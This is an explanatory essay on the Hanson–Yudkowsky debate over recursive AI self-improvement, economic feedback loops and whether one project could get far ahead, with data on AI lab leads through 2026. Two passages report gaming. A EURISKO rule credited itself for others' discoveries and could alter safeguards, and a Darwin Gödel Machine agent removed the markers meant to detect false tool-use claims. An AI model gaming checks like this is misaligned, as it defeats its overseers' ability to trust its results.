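- The metacognitive level is whatever builds the mind. For people, this is natural selection.
- The cognitive level is the work that the brain's circuits do, mostly without our knowing how.
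- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out, such as science and mathematics.
- Knowledge is what people find out, such as how gravity works.
- The object level is the actual problem, which here is the bridge.

He called the boundaries semi-arbitrary. Each level helps to produce the ones below it, but a finished bridge doesn't change the engineer's neurons.

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a chess program. It uses its algorithms and knowledge much as a human programmer would. The only difference is that programmers, rather than natural selection, produced the AI. But suppose the task is to write a better version of the algorithm the AI itself uses to store and retrieve memories. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself. The object level and the metacognitive level are then the same, because the AI's output has become part of its machinery.

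Hal Finney, a programmer who read the blog, asked whether this was a well-defined task. A new algorithm might store memories better but retrieve them worse, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what it used its memory for, so it could judge a change by how much it helped with other tasks. He agreed that an AI without this understanding would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that its programmers would probably still drive most of its progress.

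### A loop that history lacked

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain. By Yudkowsky's account, it then changed very little while people developed farming, science and industry. He saw two patterns in this history. With natural selection pushing steadily on brains, progress was constant or slightly accelerating. With brains staying much the same, people accumulated knowledge that helped them to find more, and progress was exponential or slightly faster. (He later added that this was clearer for the production of goods than for knowledge.)

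In both periods, people didn't use what they had learned to redesign their brains. An AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky wrote that the future "contains a feedback loop that the past does not", so he didn't expect past trends to continue.

Hanson answered that anyone can describe a new thing either as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar. He argued that growth had opened new channels for growth before, so what mattered was how similar those cases were to an AI changing its own architecture. Yudkowsky compared this reasoning to predicting how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere from how it flies inside it.

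Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, thought this recursion was already happening, because people think with tools and culture as well as with neurons. He imagined a woman who photographs an IQ test, sends it to a team of paid solvers abroad and gets a ridiculously high score. The camera and the solvers let her do more with the same brain.

Tyler was right that tools have made people much more capable. Yudkowsky's distinction is still reasonable, since a phone doesn't improve the brain processes that produce new ideas. But if nothing like this loop has happened before, that is also a problem for him, because we can't use history to estimate how strong it would be.

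### Earning money and reinvesting it

Four days later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky tried to make the idea precise with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. His total earnings after t years are now $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, so they still grow linearly.

The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. This isn't a strong loop either, because he would still invest only $100 a year even if he unexpectedly received $10,000. Investing 0.1% of everything he earns, including interest, would create a real but extremely weak loop. At 5% interest and with no other income, his investments would take about 14,000 years to double. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds and reinvests 80% of the interest, his investments grow by 4% a year and double about every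 17 years.

Yudkowsky's general rule, which he called "folding in", was to take a process that follows some curve over time, y = F(t), and replace it with dy/dt = F(y). The rate of progress then depends on how much progress has already been made. The table shows the result for four simple curves, where C is a fixed time that depends on the starting point.

| Original curve | After folding in | Result |
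|---|---|---|
| y = √t | y = t²/4 | Slowing growth becomes accelerating growth |
| y = t | y = e<sup>t</sup> | Steady growth becomes exponential |
| y = t² | y = 1/(C − t) | Growth becomes infinite at time C |
| y = e<sup>t</sup> | y = −ln(C − t) | Growth becomes infinite at time C |

Yudkowsky wanted equations like these to show how much a loop can change the shape of a curve, and the table shows this. He didn't think solving them could describe a real self-improving AI.

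However, the rule doesn't give the speed of the new process. Yudkowsky wrote the friend's earnings as y = At before folding in and dy/dt = Ay afterwards. The first A is a salary of $100,000 a year, and the second is a growth rate of 4% a year. The growth rate can't be calculated from the salary, because it depends on the interest and on how much the friend reinvests. For an AI, the corresponding number is how much each gain in ability speeds up the search for further gains, and nobody knew it.

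The rule also has optimism built into it. Yudkowsky told Hanson that if returns are sublinear, meaning progress slows over time, the version with the loop will be slower than the original. But his own formula gives the opposite result for y = √t. Total progress never falls, so a growth rate that depends only on total progress never falls either. Getting a stall requires adding something to the equation, such as a limited supply of improvements.

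### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's second illustration uses Moore's Law, which he took to mean that computers double in speed every 18 months. He imagined that the chip engineers were uploads (software copies of human brains) running on the same chips they designed. The rest of the economy also ran on the chips, and robots sped up at the same rate, so manual work and manufacturing kept pace.

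The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of work in nine calendar months. The doubling after that takes four and a half months. The infinite series, 18 + 9 + 4.5 and so on, adds up to only 36 months.

This assumes that the engineers get faster chips only when a doubling is complete. If they upgrade continuously, the process is even quicker. Let y be the time the engineers have experienced. The speed of their chips is e<sup>y</sup>, in suitable units, and this is also how fast they experience time, so dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. With a doubling time of 18 months, C is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

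| Chip speed compared with the start | Human engineers | Uploads, upgrading at each doubling | Uploads, upgrading continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 36 months | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 8 times | 54 months | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 1,024 times | 15 years | just under 36 months | 25.9 months |

Yudkowsky acknowledged that no physical computer can become infinitely fast. He also considered a pause in progress. Suppose that with human engineers, chips would stop improving for ten years from 2020. Uploads who started in 2008 would reach the same point after twelve years of experienced time, or eight doublings. They would then be thinking 256 times as fast as when they started, so their ten-year pause would last about two calendar weeks.

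He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He argued that someone would try to make the uploads smarter and that cheaper computing would let companies copy them. He also had no explanation of how a whole civilization came to be running on chips. He thought the scenario avoided the most interesting part of an intelligence explosion, because the engineers become faster but not smarter.

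One reader raised a more serious problem, asking how much of Moore's Law had come from the growing number of people working on chips. If the industry needed ever more researchers to keep up the pace, each doubling takes more work than the last. If it takes 50% more, the uploads' doublings add up to 72 months instead of 36. If it takes twice as much, the uploads' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and chips keep doubling every 18 months. The infinite result therefore depends on the work per doubling growing more slowly than the researchers' speed.

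### Testing the loop at Intel

The friend's imaginary $10,000 windfall suggests a general test for a strong loop, which is whether a process grows faster when you add to what it has accumulated. The uploads pass easily, because they would work 64 times as fast if they received chips from six doublings in the future.

Tyler had argued that Moore's Law was already recursive, since chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky applied the test to Intel, then the leading chip maker. He guessed that if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, chips would double in speed every nineteen months instead of every eighteen. If they got computers from 2018 that they could use but not copy, the doubling time might fall to seventeen months.

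At an 18-month doubling time, ten years make computers about a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky was therefore guessing that a hundredfold increase in computing power would speed up Intel's progress by about 6%. Even a link this weak leads to infinite growth if it holds as computers improve, but after about 175 years instead of 26 months.

He asked anyone from Intel to correct him, and a former employee named Jed did. Jed had worked in the department that develops manufacturing processes, and he thought progress was nearly proportional to computing power. Engineers use simulations to find the circuit paths that limit a chip's speed, and better simulations let them work with smaller safety margins. Jed guessed that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel complete its design cycles hundreds of times faster.

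But besides designing chips, Intel's engineers had to find ways to make transistors smaller, and Jed said that much of this took physical experiments that faster computers wouldn't speed up. Transistor size limits how many fit on a chip, so the company might have produced far more designs without getting through Moore's Law much sooner. Yudkowsky said he'd had no idea how much Intel relied on simulating its chips. His estimate was probably too low for the design work, but may have been closer for the whole process.

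Tyler objected that a test giving old computers only to Intel would leave most of the feedback loop in place, because Intel's chips also help people elsewhere write software and design equipment that Intel's engineers then use. A fairer test would take the whole economy back to 1998 computers. The effect might still be small, but a large one would show that the loop runs through many companies, as Hanson believed, rather than inside one project.

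### What Hanson thought was missing

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was using "recursion" in two senses. One was accelerating growth, but in that sense nobody could call a process recursive before showing that it accelerates. The other was a loop of growth factors in which each encourages the next, but such loops don't always accelerate. The reinvested bonds, for example, grow by the same 4% every year. If a factory spends its profits on machines but can't hire more workers, its growth may even slow, because each new machine adds less than the last.

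Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither, and that adding a recursion meant replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). Hanson then asked how Yudkowsky could have called the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart "not recursive enough", since an equation either has this form or doesn't. He also pointed out that the discussion of Intel contained no differential equations and seemed to return to the looser idea of one thing helping another.

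Yudkowsky's last answer was that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, not something a single system has or lacks. In Intel's case, he wanted to know whether more computing power would speed up progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked where the line between the two was. Yudkowsky wrote that he might be able to define it in a very simple model, but he didn't see how to extend it to more realistic ones.

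Hanson was right that the definition of recursion kept changing, but the windfall test is better than the definition. Its result can range from no effect to a very large one, so there is no need to divide systems into recursive and non-recursive. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because an AI working on itself no longer looks like a separate kind of process. Its feedback loop could be far stronger than any economy's, or weaker, and someone would have to measure it to find out.

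Hanson's other criticism was that the model leaves out labour, equipment and the share of output that people reinvest, which even the simplest growth models usually include. Economists also allow for falling returns when one of these grows without the others. Yudkowsky's uploads avoid falling returns because everything in their world speeds up together. An AI that improves only its own software would still depend on chips, electricity and experiments.

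### The compiler that stops at 25%

Yudkowsky also described two real kinds of program that can work on themselves but have never produced runaway self-improvement. The simpler is an optimizing compiler, which translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster. A programmer can write a compiler in the language it compiles and then run it on itself.

Running an optimizing compiler on itself usually produces a faster compiler that makes exactly the same improvements, because a compiler has to preserve what a program does. Running it on itself again changes nothing. Yudkowsky compared this to buying a single bond.

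He then considered a compiler with more possible improvements than it has time to try. Suppose its first pass makes it 20% faster. It can now do 20% more work in the same time, so the next pass finds 20% more improvements, and the compiler ends up 24% faster than the original. The pass after that brings it to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, which corresponds to a k of 0.2 in the nuclear pile, and the total (20 + 4 + 0.8 and so on) never goes above 25%.

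This is a real loop, and it fails only because each gain leads to too little further gain. If each gain led to another half as large, a compiler that started with the same 20% gain would end up 40% faster, and if each led to another of the same size, there would be no limit. But a compiler can find only the kinds of improvement its programmers put in, so in practice even a strong loop would run out of improvements to make.

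### EURISKO

EURISKO, the program Lenat built before Cyc, was much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Lenat wrote it in the late 1970s and early 1980s to make discoveries by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". It could apply these rules to its own rules, including the ones for making new rules. From the rule about extreme cases, for example, it derived a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

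EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game based on *Traveller*, a science-fiction role-playing game. Players had to design a fleet of spaceships under a thick book of rules and within a fixed budget. EURISKO tested designs in simulated battles, and Lenat entered the resulting fleet in the 1981 US national tournament and won. The fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a new fleet. Yudkowsky described the program as world champion, which overstates a national title.

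Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. In "EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts" (1983), he wrote that he reviewed the results after about every twelve hours of computing, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He didn't release the program during his lifetime, so most of what we know about it comes from his own papers and interviews.

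The program needed this help partly because it was poor at judging its own changes. One of its rules quickly earned nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat couldn't see how at first. Whenever another rule found something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could change any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually put a small part of the code where they couldn't alter it. A self-improving program needs a reliable way to recognize improvements, and EURISKO depended largely on Lenat for this.

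EURISKO improved some of its rules, and the new rules produced a few more improvements, but then progress stopped. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight. The program changed its rules either blindly or by simple procedures, so it couldn't tell in advance which changes were promising. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit but instead blamed a lack of knowledge, as he and Edward Feigenbaum wrote in "On the Thresholds of Knowledge" (1991).

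The two explanations are compatible, since a program that knows very little about a subject can hardly predict which changes will help. But they lead to different expectations. If Lenat was right, EURISKO gained little from access to its own rules because it had so little knowledge, and a program that starts with far more knowledge might get further with the same kind of loop.

### Training a mind instead of writing it

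Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reads its own source code, understands how its memory works and writes a better version. The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are closer to what the reader luzr expected. Their abilities are stored in billions of learned numbers, called weights, and they have no separate memory algorithm to rewrite.

The five levels are harder to separate in a neural network, because its knowledge and the algorithms it thinks with are in the same weights, and training produces both together. The metacognitive level now consists of the training process and the people who design it. An AI can work on this level by writing training code, preparing data or suggesting new architectures. But its work usually goes into a successor, so the loop is still the one I. J. Good described, in which each machine designs a better one, and each round requires at least one training run.

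An AI's output can also change the AI itself without any redesign. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems, a checking program marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The developer DeepSeek reported in "DeepSeek-R1" (2025) that this raised one model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from about 16% to 71%. The model gained knowledge and skill from its own attempts, but it didn't choose or improve the learning method, which people still control.

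Some researchers have returned to an approach like EURISKO's by letting an AI rewrite the ordinary code around a trained model. In "Darwin Gödel Machine" (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent, a program that gives a language model tools and instructions for a task. The agent proposed changes to its own code, and the system tested each new version on programming problems. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems in one standard test, up from 20%.

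This loop got much further than the compiler's, and the language model started with the broad knowledge that Lenat thought EURISKO needed. But the model's weights and the procedure for choosing which versions to develop further stayed the same. The researchers also ran into the same problem as Lenat. When they asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one version got a high score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

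Christiano argued in 2022 that self-improvement was starting to look like ordinary research. AI systems were learning to program much as people do, with the same tools, so he expected them to speed up AI development gradually, alongside other kinds of work. Yudkowsky had thought an AI might have an advantage in programming because it could sense code directly in a way that humans can't. Language models have since become very good at programming, but they learned it largely from code that people wrote.

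Yudkowsky's test for Intel also works for an AI company. Suppose its researchers could use a model from two years in the future, but couldn't look inside it or copy its design. The model could immediately write their code and suggest better experiments, but they would still have to run those experiments on the chips they already own and wait for their next model to finish training.

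## Hanson's reply that economies already improve themselves

Hanson thought the world economy was full of loops like the one at Intel, whose chips help its engineers design the next ones, and he took this as a reason to doubt that a new one would let a single project outgrow everyone else. He developed the reply in blog posts from 2008 onwards and in a book in 2016. Put together, it has five premises:

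1. Tools, firms, cities and sciences all raise their own capacity to improve.
2. The economy contains a great many of these loops, and new ones keep appearing.
3. Each loop depends on the others, so it usually contributes only a small part of total growth.
4. Other people copy, buy or rediscover most of what a loop produces, so its gains leak.
5. An AI that improves its own design is one more loop of this kind.

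If all five claims are true, self-improving AI should speed up growth for everyone, and no project should get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky mostly accepted this as a description of the past. But he denied that an AI redesigning itself is the same kind of loop as the others, and he thought its gains would be much harder to share.

### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson first made this argument in November 2008, when he opened the debate by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. He said that one kind of tool aids another if people use it to improve the other. Good steel makes better lathes possible, and better lathes help to build better steelworks. Occasionally, a set of tools aid one another so well that the whole set improves very quickly, which he called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out. He counted at most three in history that were large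 and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

UberTool's managers believe they have found the next storm, and they plan to keep their main results secret until they are ready to burst out. If we replace the tools with an AI's software, the scenario is very close to a FOOM. Hanson asked why anyone should believe in one and not the other.

Yudkowsky first answered that the company would need an idea about as important as animal brains or human brains; he thought farming was too low a standard. He would also be suspicious if the managers talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because he wouldn't expect people who really believed in their UberTool to talk that way.

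Hanson also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that help people think, and then to use those tools to build better ones. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups have understood so early, and in such detail, what a major new technology would become. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see a modern computer would have helped the team much. Most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

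One failure is weak evidence, and a team that depends on grants can collapse for reasons unrelated to its tools. The example was still useful because it led Yudkowsky to explain what he thought Engelbart had lacked.

### A mouse does not design mice

In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools didn't improve the most important part of the work. A computer makes it easy to move and correct text but doesn't help much with finding a good argument, which the brain does by processes nobody can inspect or adjust. If handling text is only a tenth as much of a writer's work as Engelbart supposed, a tool he expected to raise output by 20% would raise it by 2%. Yudkowsky had remarked the day before that a computer mouse doesn't go on to design better mice. He thought the outcome might have been very different if each click had raised the user's IQ by one point.

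Hanson asked whether an office worker with a modern computer was really only 10% more productive than one with 1950 equipment. Yudkowsky agreed that the gain was far larger for some tasks, such as difficult calculations. But he was interested only in the part of the gain that people reinvest in making better tools, and he wasn't sure that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

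The team was also too small a part of the world it depended on. It bought its chips and electricity from other companies and couldn't improve them. Yudkowsky pointed out that if you create only 1% of the progress you use, making your own work 50% better adds 0.5% to your progress. The table extends this arithmetic to show how fast a project advances compared with its rivals if it uses everything they discover, they learn nothing from it, and discoveries simply add up.

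| Project's original share of research | Becomes 1.5 times as productive | Becomes 10 times as productive | Becomes 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 times as fast | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.2 times as fast | 2.1 times | 12 times |

A team that does 1% of the research makes very little progress by itself, even if its tools make it ten times as productive. If it did 10% of the research, the same tools would let it advance twice as fast as everyone else. The leading AI developers of 2026 probably do much more than 1% of the research they rely on, so they start from a far better position than Engelbart did. Their product also contributes more directly to its own improvement than Engelbart's mouse did, since language models write code for their successors. But these developers still buy their chips from other companies, and better software doesn't directly make a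 chip factory run faster.

### A deep theory of cities

Hanson's 2010 post "Is the City-ularity Near?" is a parody of the intelligence explosion, with a city in place of a mind. He estimated that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, which would make the area's real estate worth over 30% of all real estate in developed countries. (His own figures give about 27%, and the land value is very rough because he multiplied an average price by the whole area.) People pay so much mainly because of the other people they expect to find there. Anyone who could organize another piece of land as well could sell it for trillions.

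Hanson imagined brilliant people who discover a mathematical theory of cities. They design a far better city, spend the profits on improving the theory, and soon have enough money to conquer the world. Nobody fears this, he argued, because a city works well only when people get a great many details right, and no theory supplies them all at once. He thought minds were similar, with parts that depend on each other so intricately that nobody ever knows enough to redesign the whole, and that gradual steps were therefore the best way to improve them.

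The comparison leaves out how quickly people can test a change. Nobody can copy New York, alter one rule and see the result an hour later, but an AI developer can do something like this with a program. Training a neural network already adjusts billions of interdependent numbers without anyone understanding what each one does. So even if Hanson is right that minds consist mostly of details, he may be wrong to conclude that they must improve slowly. His argument is stronger for changes that developers can test only with a long and expensive training run.

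### Whether this loop is new

Yudkowsky set AI apart because history contained no example of a mind that redesigns itself. A commenter at Overcoming Bias objected that brains have always helped to produce better brains, because people choose intelligent partners. Another replied that a woman could choose only among the men available to her and couldn't use her insight to make a substantially better one. People also choose partners for being funny or seeming faithful. A third commenter asked about people who edit the genes that shape the brain. Yudkowsky expected this kind of self-improvement to be slow, because we know so little about how genes affect brains and each generation takes about 18 years to grow up. He added that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would still have an enormous effect on society.

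Hanson replied that many important innovations let people change something they previously had to accept, and he asked why Yudkowsky called this recursive only when the thing changed was the design of a mind. Cheaper transport, for example, lets firms trade over a larger area and specialize more, and some of them then specialize in improving transport. Larger populations contain more inventors, and cheaper storage of information lets firms study more of what they do.

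Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they trusted different kinds of concepts. Hanson thought anyone could invent an abstraction that made the future look dramatic, so he preferred abstractions that researchers had already found useful on familiar problems. Yudkowsky asked how an observer following this rule would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This answer implies that his method could miss a change as large as the one Yudkowsky predicted. However, an observer free to invent new concepts could also have predicted many revolutions that never happened.

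Yudkowsky later called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on comparing the future to its own favourite example. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson replied that he did not believe in one true analogy. He granted that AIs able to change their own designs would be a new factor. But he argued that many dozens of factors had come, gone or changed in importance over the last few million years, while overall growth had sped up greatly, suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He concluded that one more factor was unlikely to produce a FOOM unless there was some reason to think it unusually powerful.

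If "many dozens" means a hundred and each of the three jumps had one main cause, about 3% of new factors produce a jump. That rate is low, but too high to ignore for something so important, and AI is hardly a factor picked at random. Hanson also thought that the three jumps came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and AIs that can copy skills to each other exactly would share them far better than people do. By his own reasoning, AI is a good candidate for a fourth jump, although that jump would be worldwide rather than local.

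Even if both men agreed that the loop is new, Yudkowsky would still need to show that it would be strong enough for a FOOM and that one project would keep most of the benefit.

### What would count as domination

The claim that no loop has ever dominated growth is ambiguous. A loop could dominate by permanently raising the growth rate, by producing most of the world's growth, or by leaving the people who had it first in control of most of the world. Only the third would be a precedent for a local FOOM.

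Industry permanently raised the growth rate and went on to produce most of the world's growth. Hanson never denied this, since industry was one of his three storms. He could also say that industry was a collection of loops involving coal, iron, steam engines, banks and much else. But industry does show that a storm of mutual improvement can change the whole economy, which someone who knew only the earlier record would have thought very unlikely.

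Britain industrialized first but did not come to control most of the world economy. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that its share of world manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880, when it had about 2.5% of the world's people. By 1900 the United States had overtaken it. Parliament had tried to keep industrial skills and machinery from spreading abroad. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and firms could not freely export many kinds of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to America anyway in 1789 and built spinning machines from memory.

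Human intelligence is a better precedent for Yudkowsky's argument. Almost all the gains from it went to our ancestors, while chimpanzees gained nothing and other human species, such as the Neanderthals, died out. But those gains went to a whole species, which took tens of thousands of years to spread around the world. No single band of hunters kept the advantage, because people could learn from their neighbours.

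Hanson thought the gains had spread more equally with each of the three jumps, mainly because information leaked more easily. Three cases are weak evidence for a trend, as he acknowledged. He expected the next jump to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those between farmers or industrial workers and their neighbours.

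Every loop is local at first, so the head start also matters. Its size depends on how many times the first group can double its capacity before others catch up. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. At these rates, if other countries take 50 years to copy an advance, a farming society grows only about 4% in the meantime, while an industrial one grows about tenfold. As growth speeds up, copying must therefore speed up too to keep the leader's advantage from widening.

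### What keeps a gain inside one project

Four days after introducing UberTool, Hanson listed factors that affect how far apart competitors end up. The gap grows if success brings resources that make the next success easier, if a few design choices determine quality, or if the first to arrive can easily seize something valuable. It shrinks if competitors supply each other, follow common standards, learn each other's secrets or own shares in each other. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added more factors, including how quickly a competitor's output improves its own resources or design.

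Several of the factors that shrink the gap apply to AI. Competing developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and hire each other's staff. Some own shares in their rivals. For example, the New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google held 14% of Anthropic.

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that AIs would find it hard to share improvements. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he described two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further thoughts on it, so their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if the two started with the same code. Sharing is harder still if their designs differ. He observed that the AI programs of 2008 almost never imported knowledge that another program had already processed. If this continued, an AI's improvements to itself would stay within that AI.

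He also doubted that the world would fill up with specialist AIs, each as good as a person at one kind of work. He compared this to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He thought an AI able to do biological research would need so many general abilities that it could learn other jobs. Language models have largely supported this, but it concerns how many kinds of work one AI can do rather than how far ahead of other AIs it can get.

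Sharing turned out to be much easier than Yudkowsky expected. AIs with different designs can't usefully exchange raw weights, but they can communicate in ordinary text. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's output, which passes on many of the other model's skills without revealing how it works inside. Developers also use similar architectures, so a published improvement to one company's model often works in another's. Yudkowsky had said that his argument depended on the state of AI in 2008 not changing drastically, but it did.

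Yudkowsky's argument about people has held up better. Better algorithms for an AI can't simply be installed in a human brain, and the brain's neurons will keep firing at the same speed. Economists usually expect even a very productive partner to gain from trading with a much less productive one. Yudkowsky argued that this can fail when explaining a job and checking the result takes more effort than the result is worth. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person might see no point in spending a subjective year on an explanation. But this would leave people behind even if a thousand AIs advanced together and shared everything, so humanity could lose its place in the economy even if Hanson is completely right about locality.

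The two men also disagreed about how much one project can do without the rest of the world. In his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson argued that futurists routinely overestimate this kind of independence. For example, they imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants those. He thought people had evolved to picture their future home as a small independent tribe and hadn't come to terms with how much they now rely on strangers.

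Yudkowsky agreed that depending on others limits a competitor's lead. He guessed that even the Soviet Union couldn't have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because it would have had no factories to make more. A machine that can build anything, including copies of itself, would be much more dangerous. He concluded that races become less stable as competitors do more of their own work. In one of his examples, which he didn't consider realistic, a country that develops uploads one day before its rivals gains 27 years of research, because the uploads think ten thousand times as fast as people.

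Muehlhauser quotes a description of a local explosion that Hanson wrote for *The Age of Em*, his book about a world of uploads. A small team and its AI would have to become better than the rest of the world combined at some mix of innovating and stealing, while everyone else, including the other AIs, was also innovating and guarding against theft. Hanson said this reminded him of a supervillain comic plot. Among his fifteen objections, he argued that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence isn't vastly more useful in research than in other work.

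The passage states each objection in only a phrase. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited didn't support such strong claims, and Muehlhauser agreed. The objections also concern a team with tiny resources. A developer with billions of dollars and some of the world's largest computers has a much smaller gap to close, though it must still outdo everyone else combined.

In another comment on the passage, J. Storrs Hall, who writes about the future of technology, described a different loop, in which AI that starts to work attracts money and talent, which produce better results and attract still more money. He compared this to the boom in aviation after the Wright brothers demonstrated their aeroplane in France. He thought something similar was already happening to AI in 2016, and events over the following ten years have strongly supported his view. This loop runs through investors, universities,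 chip makers and competing laboratories, much as Hanson would have expected.

### How long AI developers keep a lead

Hanson noted in *Foom Update* that the best systems of 2022 were only slightly ahead of their nearest rivals. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has since counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. The average across those 18 periods was also about seven weeks, so long leads must have been rare.

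The leading models were still close in late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the highest-scoring public model, with 65 points on an index that combines many tests. But the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that it led only at its maximum setting and tied with the other leading models at 62 on a more reasonable one. Anthropic's lead therefore depended partly on how much computing power the user was willing to pay for.

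The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is another measure of leakage. Epoch AI had put this lag at about four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

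The lag is longer in some fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and computer security skills matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points on the general index, well below 65, though a recent change in the index's method had somewhat disadvantaged Chinese models.

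These figures depend heavily on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warned against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. A test that the best models have nearly mastered will make the models behind them look closer than they are. Still, a range of three to seven months is short compared with the decades that other countries took to catch up with British industry.

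Hanson's premise about leakage has therefore held up well so far, but companies and governments can slow the leaks. According to Tom's Hardware, the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to imitate. By the article's estimate, these obstacles could extend the Chinese lag, now between three and six months, to nine months.

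Some developers also share less than they used to. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has grown. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1, and it later switched to a closed model, Muse Spark. RedMonk found that developers increasingly delayed releases for commercial reasons rather than for safety.

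Public scores also exclude unreleased models, so they can't be used to measure the leads that developers hold in private. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, four times as long as the median lead in Epoch AI's count, outsiders could not have known how far ahead it was. Competitors can't distil a model if they never see its output, and a company that uses its best model only for its own research is following UberTool's plan quite closely.

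Secrecy is expensive, though, because the leading developers need revenue to pay for chips and data centres, and their customers have alternatives. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. A developer that kept its best model to itself for a year would lose sales while still paying for its computers. It might accept this if the model sped up the developer's research enough, and a local lead would matter most in that case.

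The advantage from a three-month lead also depends on how fast capacity grows. If an AI developer's capacity doubles once a year, a lead of 93 days makes it about 19% more capable than its rival. If capacity doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about ten thousand times. Hanson thought that the next jump might make the world economy double every few weeks or months. At that speed, his argument would require ideas to leak much faster than they do now. A FOOM that took three weeks would be over before a rival 93 days behind had reached the leader's starting point.

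## Whether reinvested intelligence fizzles, grows steadily or explodes

A three-month lead matters a great deal if AI improves fast, but little if it improves slowly. In his post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that anything between these two cases was unlikely. He wrote that when a process's rate of progress depends on the progress it has already made, "it should either flatline or blow up". He argued that a soft takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and compared this to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole.

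He cited the history of evolution and culture, in which progress had been steady or accelerating even though its results were never used to redesign the minds doing the work. Since progress hadn't slowed down without this feedback, he thought it was unlikely to settle at a gentle pace with it. He came close to saying that history ruled out a soft takeoff, but he allowed two ways it could still happen. The curves might change drastically just beyond the known range, or intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. The next day he called the second possibility a fairy tale, and asked why the easy improvements should run out near human ability rather than far above it.

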